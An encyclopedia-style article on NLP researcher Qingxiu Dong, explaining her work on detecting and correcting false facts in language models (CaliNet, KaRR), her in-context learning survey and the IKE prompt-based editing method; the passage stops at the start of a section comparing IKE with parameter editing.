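# Qingxiu Dong: research on factual knowledge and in-context learning in language models

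## Education, collaborators and career

Qingxiu Dong is a natural language processing researcher who did doctoral work at Peking University and has worked with Microsoft Research since at least September 2023. Dong's best-known paper is *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024), an overview of how language models learn a task from a few examples in their input. Dong is also first author of CaliNet, a 2022 method for correcting false facts inside a model, and joint first author of Reinforcement Pre-Training, a 2025 proposal to reward a model for correctly predicting the next word of ordinary text. Dong is a co-author, with Ce Zheng as first author, of IKE, a 2023 method that changes a model's answers about chosen facts through its input alone.

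According to Dong's homepage, Dong received a B.S. in mathematics from Minzu University of China in July 2021, then began doctoral study in computer science at Peking University under Zhifang Sui. The page also lists research internships at Microsoft Research Asia, Shanghai AI Lab and Tencent, without dates. Dong won China's National Scholarship for undergraduates in 2018 and 2019, the President Scholarship for doctoral students and the Schlumberger Scholarship in 2022, and the Yang Fuqing–Wang Yang Academician Scholarship in 2024. Dong has reviewed papers for the journal *Computational Linguistics* and for several major machine learning and language conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR.

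### Publications and co-authors

Dong began doing research before finishing a first degree. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two first-author preprints by Dong from 2021, one from January and one from April. Sui is a co-author of the April preprint, which is about problems in evaluating language systems. By December 2025, dblp listed eighteen conference papers and one journal article by Dong, and a larger number of preprints, many of them earlier versions of the same work. Dong is first author of six of the nineteen published papers.

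Dong's earliest papers are mostly about data sets and tests. ParaSCI, written with Xiaojun Wan and Yue Cao, is a collection of about 350,000 pairs of sentences from scientific papers that mean roughly the same thing. Programs that reword text can learn from such pairs. The team found them by gathering different definitions of the same term and sentences in which different papers cite the same work. *Premise-based Multimodal Reasoning*, a 2022 paper, presents a test in which a model sees a still from a film with a line of background text and has to pick the one true statement out of four. Dong and twelve co-authors built 15,360 such items with the help of paid annotators.

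In 2022 Dong's research turned to what language models know. CaliNet came out that autumn, and in 2023 Dong was first author of *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, which proposes a way to measure a model's knowledge of facts. Dong also contributed to related projects under other first authors. One of them, *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, found that OPT-175B, a large model of the time, came close to human accuracy on what objects are made of, at 85%, but did no better than guessing on which objects are heavier. The survey of in-context learning first appeared as a preprint with ten authors at the start of 2023, and the version published at the EMNLP conference in 2024 has thirteen.

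Since 2024, most of Dong's leading work has concerned synthetic data, which is training data written by a model instead of people, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor the kinds of attempts that score well. Dong was second author of *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* in February 2024 and first author of *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* that October. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* followed in June 2025. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), about models that keep learning after release, appeared in March 2026.

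A few papers fall outside this sequence. *Large Language Model for Science: A Study on P vs. NP*, from September 2023, applies a language model to the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Qingxiu Dong shares first authorship with Li Dong of Microsoft Research and Ke Xu, and wrote a short follow-up with Xu and Guangyan Zhou in January 2024. Dong has also co-authored papers on machine translation, faster text generation and olympiad mathematics.

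The table sets out Dong's part in the papers that matter most for what follows.

| Work | Year and venue | Dong's part |
|---|---|---|
| ParaSCI | 2021, EACL | First of three authors |
| CaliNet | 2022, Findings of EMNLP | First of six |
| Statistical Knowledge Assessment | 2023, NeurIPS | First of five |
| IKE | 2023, EMNLP | Third of seven |
| In-context learning survey by Dong, Li and colleagues | 2024, EMNLP | First of thirteen |
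| Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch | 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Second of twenty |
| Self-Boosting Large Language Models | 2025, ICLR | First of five |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | June 2025, preprint | Joint first with Li Dong |
| Online Experiential Learning by Dong, Ye and colleagues | March 2026, preprint | One of three equal contributors |

Dong wrote most of this work with two groups of co-authors. Sui, the adviser at Peking University, co-wrote thirteen of the nineteen conference and journal papers. In the years when Dong wrote about stored facts and in-context learning, Sui's co-authors on these papers usually included Damai Dai, Jingjing Xu or Heming Xia. Xu co-wrote eight of the nineteen, all from 2022 to 2024. Two people named Lei Li also wrote with Dong. One is the last author of CaliNet, the other is the second author of IKE, and both co-wrote the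 survey.

A second group of collaborators is at Microsoft Research and centers on Li Dong and Furu Wei. Microsoft Research's *“论文奖项高产户”董力的自我修养* (2021), a profile in Chinese, describes Li Dong as a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia who had finished a doctorate three years earlier and had already won several paper awards. Li Dong and Wei are both co-authors on twelve of Qingxiu Dong's papers from September 2023 to March 2026, and Qingxiu Dong is first or joint first author on four of those. Xingxing Zhang, a principal researcher in the General Artificial Intelligence Group at Microsoft Research Asia, is another regular collaborator. Zhang's listed interests include synthetic data and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check.

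The Peking University and Microsoft groups shared collaborators before Qingxiu Dong joined the Microsoft group. The publication list on Li Dong's homepage, *Research Interests* (2026), includes *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a 2022 paper by Dai, Li Dong, Yaru Hao, Sui and Wei on where a model stores facts. Li Dong was then mentoring Dai as a student at Microsoft, and Dai was second author of CaliNet the same year. Sui also co-authored several of the Microsoft papers, including Reinforcement Pre-Training, so the link with Peking University continued after the change of subject around 2024.

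### Present role

A copy of Dong's homepage from June 2026 describes Dong as a fourth-year PhD student. That description is probably about a year out of date, since a doctorate begun in autumn 2021 would have been in its fourth year in 2024–25, and the latest award on the page is from 2024.

Papers from 2026 suggest that Qingxiu Dong works at Microsoft. *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Li Dong and colleagues, 2026), a January paper on reasoning with several candidate words at once, lists Microsoft Research as Qingxiu Dong's only affiliation and notes an internship only for the first author, Yao Tang. A March paper by Qingxiu Dong, Tianzhu Ye and colleagues lists Microsoft Research for every author and mentions no internships. It names Qingxiu Dong first, although Microsoft's list of Li Dong's publications puts Ye first. The order matters little, since Qingxiu Dong, Ye and Li Dong declare equal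 contributions.

Li Dong's publication list is evidence to the contrary. It marks students mentored at Microsoft Research, and the February 2026 copy marks Qingxiu Dong on every joint paper, including *Multiplex Thinking*. A person marked on earlier papers is not always marked on later ones; Ye, for example, has the mark on papers from June 2025 but not on one from November. So the January paper may rest on work that Qingxiu Dong did while still a student. That copy of the list does not cover the March paper, which came out later.

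Dong's last documented affiliation is Microsoft Research, in March 2026. It is unclear whether Dong held a permanent post there, or when the doctorate ended, if it has. Qingxiu Dong is not an author of a sequel published in July, *LLM-as-a-Coach* by Ye, Li Dong and colleagues (2026), but this is weak evidence of a departure because the group publishes many papers without Qingxiu Dong. The July paper lists two of its authors under Tsinghua University and Peking University, which suggests that the team names a university where one applies. This makes it slightly more likely that Qingxiu Dong had left Peking University by March.

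Dong has no known public statement on AI risk or AI policy, either on the homepage or in web and news searches by name. Dong's views can only be inferred from the papers, which are about methods. The homepage lists Dong's current interests as synthetic data and the self-improvement of language models. The closest thing to a forecast is in the March 2026 paper, where Dong and colleagues object that developers train a model, release it and then discard everything it encounters in use. They expect learning from deployment to become essential to the next stage of development. The paper has six authors, so this should not be treated as Dong's personal position.

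People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, read some of this research. *In-Context Learning: An Alignment Survey* cites the early version of Dong's survey as a general overview of the field and notes that it is mostly about making in-context learning work better.

### How a model comes to hold a wrong fact

Most of Dong's work starts from pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words before they are adapted to any task. For a long time, researchers who wanted to transfer learning from one task to another relied on hand-labelled data. *A brief history of pre-trained models* explains that pretraining needs no such labels, because when a word in the text is hidden, the correct prediction is the word itself.

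Everything the model learns this way goes into its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is". The model uses its parameters to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). Training then compares this forecast with the word that really came next, and measures the error as

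−log p(next word | words so far).

The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the true word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave the word a probability of one in a hundred. Training shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of sentences. A model trained on enough text about Kazakhstan gives the name of the capital a high probability, and in that sense it has stored a fact.

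Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed it back in September 2022. A model whose training text stops in 2021 may well still give "Nur-Sultan" as the capital, because its parameters did not change when the name did. A model can also learn a false fact from the start, because the error measure rewards agreement with the training text whether or not the text is true. A mistake repeated on many websites can become the most probable answer, and so can a name that often appears in the same sentences as the right one.

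Correcting such a fact in a language model is harder than correcting it in an encyclopedia, because the model has no entry for Kazakhstan to edit. The parameters that produce "Nur-Sultan" also help produce answers about other things. Retraining the whole model on newer text would help, but it is expensive. A cheaper option is fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of data, in this case sentences that name Astana as the capital. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the correction lasts. However, fine-tuning can also disturb answers that were right before, and the correction may not carry over to questions that word the same fact differently.

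A model's answers can also be changed through the prompt, the text it is given, without changing its parameters. If the prompt begins by stating that Kazakhstan restored the name Astana in 2022, a capable model will usually answer accordingly, but only while that sentence is in the prompt. A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task. In in-context learning, the model follows their pattern in a new case. CaliNet corrects facts by adding a small set of parameters to the model and training them, whereas IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with demonstrations of when to use it and when to ignore it.

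## Finding and correcting false facts stored in a model

*Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2022) proposes a score for finding false facts in a model and a small added layer, CaliNet, for correcting them. Dong and Damai Dai are joint first authors. The team tested both methods on T5, a Google model that learned to fill gaps in text. They used versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters, which are very small by present standards.

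Dong and Dai use "calibrating" in the title to mean replacing wrong facts with right ones. In most machine learning research, a calibrated model is one whose confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A model can have many facts wrong and still be well calibrated in that sense, provided its confidence in those facts is low.

### Why the top guess is a poor test

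Most tests of stored facts in 2022 followed LAMA, a 2019 benchmark by Fabio Petroni and colleagues. The model gets a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and passes if its most probable word is the right one. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of such tests by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, covers 44 data sets and notes that small changes in wording can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same.

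Dong and Dai objected to ranking for two other reasons. One is that many questions have several right answers, but only one can rank first. For "Germany shares border with ___", the model's top three predictions were France, Russia and Austria. A ranking test therefore marks the border with the Czech Republic as unknown, even though France and Austria are also correct.

Ranking also favors frequent words and words that often occur near the subject. The model correctly ranked "Hindu" first for the religion of Adi Shankara, an Indian philosopher, but it also ranked "Hindu" first in the sentence "Adi Shankara is against the ___ religion". The name and the word occur together so often that the model can pass the test without having learned how they are related.

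The 2022 score avoids both problems by keeping the subject and the answer fixed and changing the relation between them:

score = P(object | subject, true relation) ÷ average P(object | subject, false relation)

P is the probability that the model gives to the object, and the full formula adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator to keep the ratio stable. For each relation, Dong and colleagues wrote three false sentence patterns that call for the same kind of word as the true one. Suppose a model gives "Czech Republic" a probability of 0.089 after "Germany shares border with", and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 after three false versions of the sentence. The false versions average 0.02, so the score is 0.089 ÷ 0.02 = 4.45. These probabilities are invented, but 4.45 is the score they report for this fact. Scores below 1 count as false, and "Hindu" scored 0.98 for Adi Shankara. By this rule,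 T5 had nearly half of a random sample of facts wrong.

"False" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A score below 1 means that the true relation does not make the right answer more likely, which can happen when the model has not learned the fact. A score above 1 does not guarantee a right answer either. A model with training text from before 2022 could easily give "Astana" a higher probability after "The capital of Kazakhstan is" than after a false sentence, and still give "Nur-Sultan" a higher probability than "Astana" after the true one.

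The result also depends heavily on the false sentences. The paper's appendix describes a failure with native languages, where the three false patterns were that a person "cannot speak", "have learned" or "is teaching" the language. The average score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which Dong and Dai considered far too high. People learn and teach many things besides languages, so the probability of any one language after those words is low, and dividing by it inflates the score. People have also usually learned their native language, so the "have learned" pattern is not false.

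### How CaliNet adds a correction

CaliNet builds on the theory that language models store facts in their feed-forward layers. T5, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a stack of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately and, according to the theory, works like a memory made of keys and values.

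At each position in the text, a list of numbers, h, represents what the model has computed so far. The feed-forward layer compares h with several thousand stored lists called keys, one for each neuron. The better a key matches, the more strongly its neuron responds. Each neuron also has a stored list called its value, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its neuron's response. One neuron's key might match text about Kazakhstan's capital, and its value would make the name of a particular city more likely.

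The main evidence that these memories hold facts came from Dai, Li Dong and colleagues (2021), who studied BERT, another gap-filling model, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. To measure a neuron's contribution to a fact, they raised its activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the fact, about four per fact. Switching these "knowledge neurons" off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons picked only for being active had almost no effect.

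CaliNet adds new keys and values beside the old ones. If K and V are the original keys and values, and K̃ and Ṽ the new ones, then

FFN(h) = GELU(hKᵀ)V

ΔFFN(h) = GELU(hK̃ᵀ)Ṽ

corrected output = FFN(h) + ΔFFN(h)

GELU is a standard function that passes strong matches through and reduces weak or negative ones to nearly zero. To correct 100 facts, the team added 64 pairs of keys and values to the last layer of T5-base, the smaller model. Each key or value is a list of 768 numbers, so the pairs add about 98,000 parameters in total.

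The training works as follows:

1. The team takes the facts that scored below 1 and writes each one in more than five ways, using sentence patterns from an existing collection called ParaRel.
2. In each sentence they hide one of the two names. "Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "___ was born in Hawaii" or "Obama is native to ___".
3. They freeze all of T5's original parameters and train only the new ones to fill the gaps.
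4. They test the result on wordings that the training did not include, such as "Obama is a ___-born person".

Because the old parameters do not change, the old association remains in the model and the new layer has to outweigh it. Removing the layer would restore the original model exactly. To see what the new layer had learned, the team looked at which words each value made more likely. They judged that nearly 80% of a sample of 100 values stood for a recognizable concept. In one case, T5's top guesses for the profession of Alice Hollister, a film actress, were "lawyer" and "writer". With CaliNet, the top guesses were "film" and related words, including "actress".

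*Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), with Dong as third author, uses the same kind of added layer to give T5 new facts from Wikipedia. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023), a similar design by other researchers, adds a single neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it corrects.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later called the theory behind knowledge neurons an oversimplification at best. Using the same method that had been used to find knowledge neurons, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those", so the method picks out grammar as readily as facts. They also found that changing the activity of such neurons shifts probabilities but has little effect on which word the model ranks as most likely.

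*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that these neurons direct information without storing it. In a test on only 20 prompts, turning off the 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, when it should have fallen if the neurons stored the facts. Single neurons may still be good units for studying a model, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to pick out a model's concepts.

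CaliNet does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because a layer added at the end of the network can change the output no matter where the original fact is stored. Dong and Dai note that the method could also be attached to other parts of a model. The criticism applies more to their explanation of why the method works.

### How well the corrections worked

The table compares CaliNet on T5-base with continuing to train all the model's parameters on the same sentences. Exact match is the share of gaps the model filled with exactly the expected words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely words.

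| Facts | Method | Parameters trained | False rate | Exact match | Language perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No correction | 0 | 48.10% | 0.63% | 89.21 |
| 100 | CaliNet | 0.1 million | 17.09% | 81.65% | 54.45 |
| 100 | All parameters | 220 million | 13.29% | 87.34% | 116.52 |
| 1,000 | No correction | 0 | 51.34% | 0.94% | 60.64 |
| 1,000 | CaliNet | 0.5 million | 18.30% | 71.18% | 46.71 |
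| 1,000 | All parameters | 220 million | 18.23% | 78.15% | 139.96 |

CaliNet performed almost as well as full training with a tiny fraction of the parameters. With 1,000 facts, their false rates were almost equal, though full training had a higher exact match. CaliNet's exact match was 100% for ten facts and above 60% for 5,000. Raising its capacity from 16 to 256 key-value pairs increased exact match on 1,000 facts from 18% to 71%, but going up to 3,072 pairs added only two more points.

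The fall in the false rate is better evidence than the rise in exact match from below 1%, which overstates the improvement. Exact match brings back the problem of several right answers. The test includes gaps such as "___ was native to Hawaii", where the only accepted answer is Obama, and the original model had little chance of guessing which of many people the team had in mind.

CaliNet improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts words in general, while full training made it worse. Dong and Dai conclude that their method preserves the model's language ability. But they measured perplexity by hiding random words in their own test sentences, which are short statements of fact much like the training sentences. The result shows that CaliNet did less harm than full training on text of that kind, but it gives little evidence about stories, conversations or long documents.

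Dong and colleagues acknowledge that sentences made from templates are artificial, and had three people write 50 test facts by hand. On these, the false rate fell by 35.61%. They call this consistent with the main result, which is true if the figure means percentage points. They also list reliance on existing databases of facts as a limitation, and say the method cannot correct every error.

### Do the corrections help with other tasks?

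The team also claims that corrected facts carry over to question answering. To test this, they trained T5 to answer WebQuestions, a standard set of short factual questions, and noted which test questions it got wrong. They collected every fact in their database that mentioned a person, place or thing from those questions, and trained CaliNet on these facts. Then they trained the corrected model on WebQuestions and gave it the same test.

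Exact match on the questions chosen for correction rose from 0 to 10.77%. On the remaining questions it fell from 32.41% to 31.65%, so the overall score hardly changed, from 29.94% to 30.06%.

The overall gain was probably two questions. The percentages fit a test of 1,710 questions, the size of the WebQuestions test in the Neural Knowledge Bank paper, with 130 in the corrected group. The CaliNet paper gives 81 for this group, but no whole number of right answers out of 81 comes to 10.77%. If these counts are right, the corrected model answered 14 of the chosen questions correctly and 12 fewer of the others than before. Full training had a net gain of 16. On TriviaQA, a second set of questions, CaliNet raised the overall score from 21.63% to 21.70%.

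Even the 10.77% overstates the improvement, because the corrected group consisted of questions that the first model had missed, so its score started at zero and could only rise. A second round of ordinary training might also have corrected some of these answers by chance, and the paper reports no such comparison. The team also needed to know which test questions the model would miss before choosing the facts to correct. The experiment suggests that a stored correction can sometimes carry over to a differently worded question, but it does not show that CaliNet makes a model noticeably better at answering questions in general.

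### KaRR: a measure across many wordings

A year later, Dong returned to detection in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because the same model may fail when the wording changes. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, correctly gave William Shakespeare's job as "playwright", but answered "boatman" when the prompt used his nickname, "Swan of Avon".

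Their measure, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), adds up probabilities over many ways of writing the same fact. It uses alternative names for the subject, different phrasings of the relation, and alternative names for the answer, so that "dramatist" counts as well as "playwright". It then makes two comparisons:

KaRR_r = P(object | subject, relation) ÷ P(object | subject)

KaRR_s = P(object | subject, relation) ÷ P(object | relation)

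KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

The first ratio shows how much specifying the relation raises the probability of the answer, compared with other statements about Shakespeare. The second shows how much specifying Shakespeare raises it, compared with statements about other people's occupations. Suppose the model gives "playwright" and its synonyms a probability of 0.30 for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.01 for sentences about Shakespeare with other relations, and 0.02 for other people's occupations. The ratios are 30 and 15, and KaRR is √450, or about 21.2. The team counted a fact as known only if its KaRR was above 22, so this one would not count.

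The second ratio, KaRR_s, corrects a weakness in the 2022 score. Some models give "America" as the most likely birthplace whoever the person is. The 2022 score compares birthplace sentences only with false sentences about the same person, so it could credit such a model with a fact it had only guessed. KaRR_s would be close to 1 in that case, because the model gives "America" for everyone. KaRR also draws its comparison relations from a large set, so it depends less on a few badly chosen false sentences like those for native languages.

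The team tested 20 models on 10,691 facts covering 600 kinds of relation. A model's overall score is the percentage of facts above the threshold. The highest was 23.06, for the 175-billion-parameter OPT, and the lowest was 3.22, for T5-large. Larger models of the same family generally did better, but sometimes only slightly. LLaMA scored 12.37 with 7 billion parameters and 14.56 with 65 billion. Further training on instructions could raise or lower the score. LLaMA scored 13.86 with 13 billion parameters. Of two chat models built on that version, Alpaca scored 8.24 and Vicuna scored 19.50.

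To check KaRR against human judgment, three people wrote roughly ten prompts for each of 410 facts, and three others rated the answers of one model, GPT2-XL. The agreement between KaRR and the raters was 0.43 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. This means KaRR and the raters put two facts in the same order roughly seven times in ten. Dong and colleagues call this agreement strong, though "moderate" seems closer. It was higher than for the alternatives, including a LAMA-style test at 0.17 and a simple average over many prompts at 0.32.

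KaRR also identified 95% of the facts that the raters judged GPT2-XL not to know reliably. That figure alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a test that labeled every fact unknown would identify all of them. The threshold is also a weak point, because the team chose 22 to make KaRR match the share of facts that people thought GPT2-XL knew, then used the same number for the other 19 models.

KaRR shares one flaw with the 2022 score. It compares the right answer's probability across different sentences, not directly with a wrong answer's probability, so a model that gives "Nur-Sultan" a higher probability than "Astana" could still get a high score for "Astana". The paper lists other limits: KaRR is slow, covers only simple facts that link two things, and needs access to a model's word probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

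### How researchers assess stored facts now

Both measures are now mainly of historical interest, but recent work addresses the same problems. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) returned to ranking. For each question, they collected about 1,000 answers from the model, marked each as right or wrong, and measured how often a right answer scored above a wrong one. This method allows for several correct wordings and also detects when a wrong answer scores above right ones.

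They scored the answers using both the model's output probabilities and its internal activity. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal scores showed 40% more knowledge on average than the output probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the right fact.

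Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion for much larger models, using only their written answers. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original Wikipedia passage, then tested whether the model could answer separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, they recalled many of these.

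This changes what a correction method should aim at. CaliNet treats a low score as a sign that the right fact must be added to the model, whereas many errors in these newer models seem to be failures to retrieve a fact they already store. Calderon and colleagues also found that rephrasing a question had no significant effect, though Dong's 2023 paper would suggest that wording matters more. Reversing the question did have an effect, as did asking about obscure subjects. Their test leaves out facts that change over time, so it would not detect an outdated capital.

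All these tests start from facts that researchers choose in advance. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) instead prompts GPT-4.1 for facts, then for facts about the things mentioned in its answers, and so on. This produces a browsable collection of 100 million statements, which can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for.

Public comparisons of models now also consider what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six fields and deducts points for wrong guesses. In September 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, at 44. The penalty favors models that recognize when they are likely to be wrong, which is close to the usual meaning of calibration.

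## Learning and editing facts through the prompt

In-context learning drew more interest after 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A preprint of Dong's survey of the resulting research appeared in January 2023, and a preprint of the IKE paper followed in May.

### A formal definition

Dong and Li define in-context learning formally as a choice among possible answers. The prompt contains a context C, made up of an optional instruction and k demonstrations, each pairing an input with its answer. For a new input x and a list of possible answers y₁ to yₘ, the model gives each answer a score:

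P(yⱼ | x) = f(yⱼ, C, x)

prediction = the yⱼ with the highest P(yⱼ | x)

Suppose the instruction is to label film reviews as positive or negative. One demonstration pairs "I smiled all the way home" with "positive", and another "Two hours I will never get back" with "negative". The new review is "The jokes never land". If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.62 as the next word and "positive" 0.21, the prediction is "negative". The remaining 0.17 belongs to words other than the two labels and is ignored. Dong and Li distinguish in-context learning from the older field of few-shot learning, which uses a few examples to adjust the model's parameters.

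The function f can take several forms. The example uses the direct method, which is the fastest but requires the answer to come at the end of the text. A second method inserts each answer and compares the perplexity of the resulting texts, so the answer can appear anywhere. The channel method compares how probable the review is after each label. If "The jokes never land" has a probability of six in a billion after "negative" and two in a billion after "positive", the prediction is again "negative". This method does not account for how common each label is, which can help when most of the demonstrations have the same label.

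The definition works best for tasks with a short list of possible answers. Dong and Li allow the list to contain free text, but for an essay or a conversation, the list would have to include every possible response.

### What the survey covers

Dong and Li divide the field into training, prompt design (which includes scoring) and explanations of why in-context learning works. Ordinary pretraining produces in-context learning, but extra training can strengthen it. Some researchers group related documents together in the pretraining text, so the model gets practice using earlier passages to predict later ones. Others fine-tune the model on many tasks laid out as demonstrations. In symbol tuning, they replace labels such as "positive" with arbitrary words such as "foo", so the model can learn what a label means only from the demonstrations.

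Results also depend on which demonstrations go into the prompt and in what order. A common approach is to pick the examples most similar to the new input and put the closest one last. Dong and Li compared three selection methods on five tasks. The first takes the nearest examples, the second picks a varied and representative set, and the third searches among near examples for the combination that lets the model encode the answer most compactly. On GPT-2, an early model, the methods' average scores ranged from 34.9 to 54.4. On Llama 3 they ranged only from 70.5 to 71.5. Dong and Li conclude that the best method depends on the model, but judging by these scores, the choice also seems to matter much less for newer models.

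The first version was titled *A Survey for In-context Learning*. The 2024 version added Jingyuan Ma, Rui Li and Heming Xia as authors, and its preprint also lists Tianyu Liu. The tests on Llama 3 must be new because they rely on later work, as must the discussion of very long prompts, where adding demonstrations does not always help and can do harm. Much of the evidence on whether demonstrations teach a model anything also dates from 2023.

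### Do demonstrations teach a task or only identify one?

One explanation in the survey treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model has met many tasks in pretraining, and the demonstrations help it work out which one it now faces. If θ stands for a task, then

P(y | C, x) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | C, x), summed over all tasks θ

Suppose the model starts with even odds between labeling a review's sentiment and labeling its topic, and each demonstration is four times as likely under the sentiment task. After three demonstrations, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of sentiment. On this account, the demonstrations only help the model identify a task it already knows.

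Another explanation compares in-context learning with training. Damai Dai, Li Dong and others worked with a simplified form of attention, in which the output for a query q is

Wq + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

W represents what the layer would do without demonstrations, and the k's and v's come from the demonstrations. The sum of the k and v terms has the same form as the change one training step would make to W, so the demonstrations behave like a temporary update to W. Dong and Li note that researchers disagree about whether such results apply to real models, since most of the studies use simplified ones.

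*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) provides the best-known evidence that demonstrations only identify a task. Replacing their correct labels with random ones barely lowered scores on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The demonstrations still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

Later studies found that correct labels do matter, and that some models can learn reversed or meaningless ones. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated task recognition, which is identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned in pretraining, from task learning, which is learning a new link between inputs and labels. In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, recognition alone gave fair results but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as model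 size increased, and it improved steadily with more demonstrations.

In a test from *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), the demonstrations put an unfamiliar symbol between two numbers, and the hidden rule is to add the numbers and then add one. For 51 and 36, ordinary addition gives 87 and the hidden rule gives 88. With a few demonstrations the model uses ordinary addition, which it already knows, and with more it learns the new rule.

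Work from 2025 also supports the view that models do both. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Recognition heads focus more on the labels in the demonstrations and are deeper in the network, while learning heads focus more on the new input. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues tested models on patterns of random tokens that the models were very unlikely to have memorized. The models could continue the patterns, so they were not just recalling text. But they did worse when the tokens were rare, which would not affect a program that simply follows a rule.

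The random-label result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. It shows that a model can do without correct examples when the task and labels are familiar, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn from them. It is still unclear how reliable this learning is. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but concludes from large-scale tests that it generalizes poorly across tasks. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a much simpler kind of learner on a regression task. The learner first found the general rule and then gradually memorized its training tasks, so in that case the general rule was a form of incomplete memorization.

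### How IKE edits a fact

Editing a fact through the prompt is a demanding use of in-context learning because the model has to follow a statement that contradicts what its parameters encode, and recognize which questions that statement affects. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) designed in-context knowledge editing (IKE) to help models do both. Ce Zheng also co-wrote the survey.

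Each IKE demonstration contains a new fact, a prompt and the right response to it. There are three kinds:

- **Copy** demonstrations repeat the wording of the new fact and give the new answer. They teach the model to accept the fact.
- **Update** demonstrations word the fact differently and still give the new answer. They teach the model to apply the fact to paraphrases.
- **Retain** demonstrations ask about something else and give the original answer. They teach the model to leave other facts alone.

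To edit a fact, IKE searches a collection of past edits for the 32 most similar ones and uses them as demonstrations. It measures similarity by turning each edit into a list of numbers with a small language model and comparing the lists. The most similar edit goes last, next to the question. Of the 32 demonstrations, 4 are copy, 12 are update and 16 are retain (a 1:3:4 ratio).

The table shows a shortened, invented prompt for a model that still gives Nur-Sultan as the capital of Kazakhstan.

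| Part of the prompt | New fact | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The capital of Peru is Cusco | The capital of Peru is | Cusco |
| Update | The capital of Australia is Sydney | Australia's seat of government is in | Sydney |
| Retain | The capital of Kenya is Mombasa | The capital of Ghana is | Accra |
| The edit | The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana | Kazakhstan's seat of government is in | (left for the model) |

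The new facts in the demonstrations are deliberately false. A model that relied on its memory would answer "Lima" and "Canberra", so the demonstrations show that a stated fact takes priority over memory. The retain row shows the limit of this priority. If the last prompt were about the capital of Uzbekistan instead, the model should still answer "Tashkent".

### Comparison with changing the parameters

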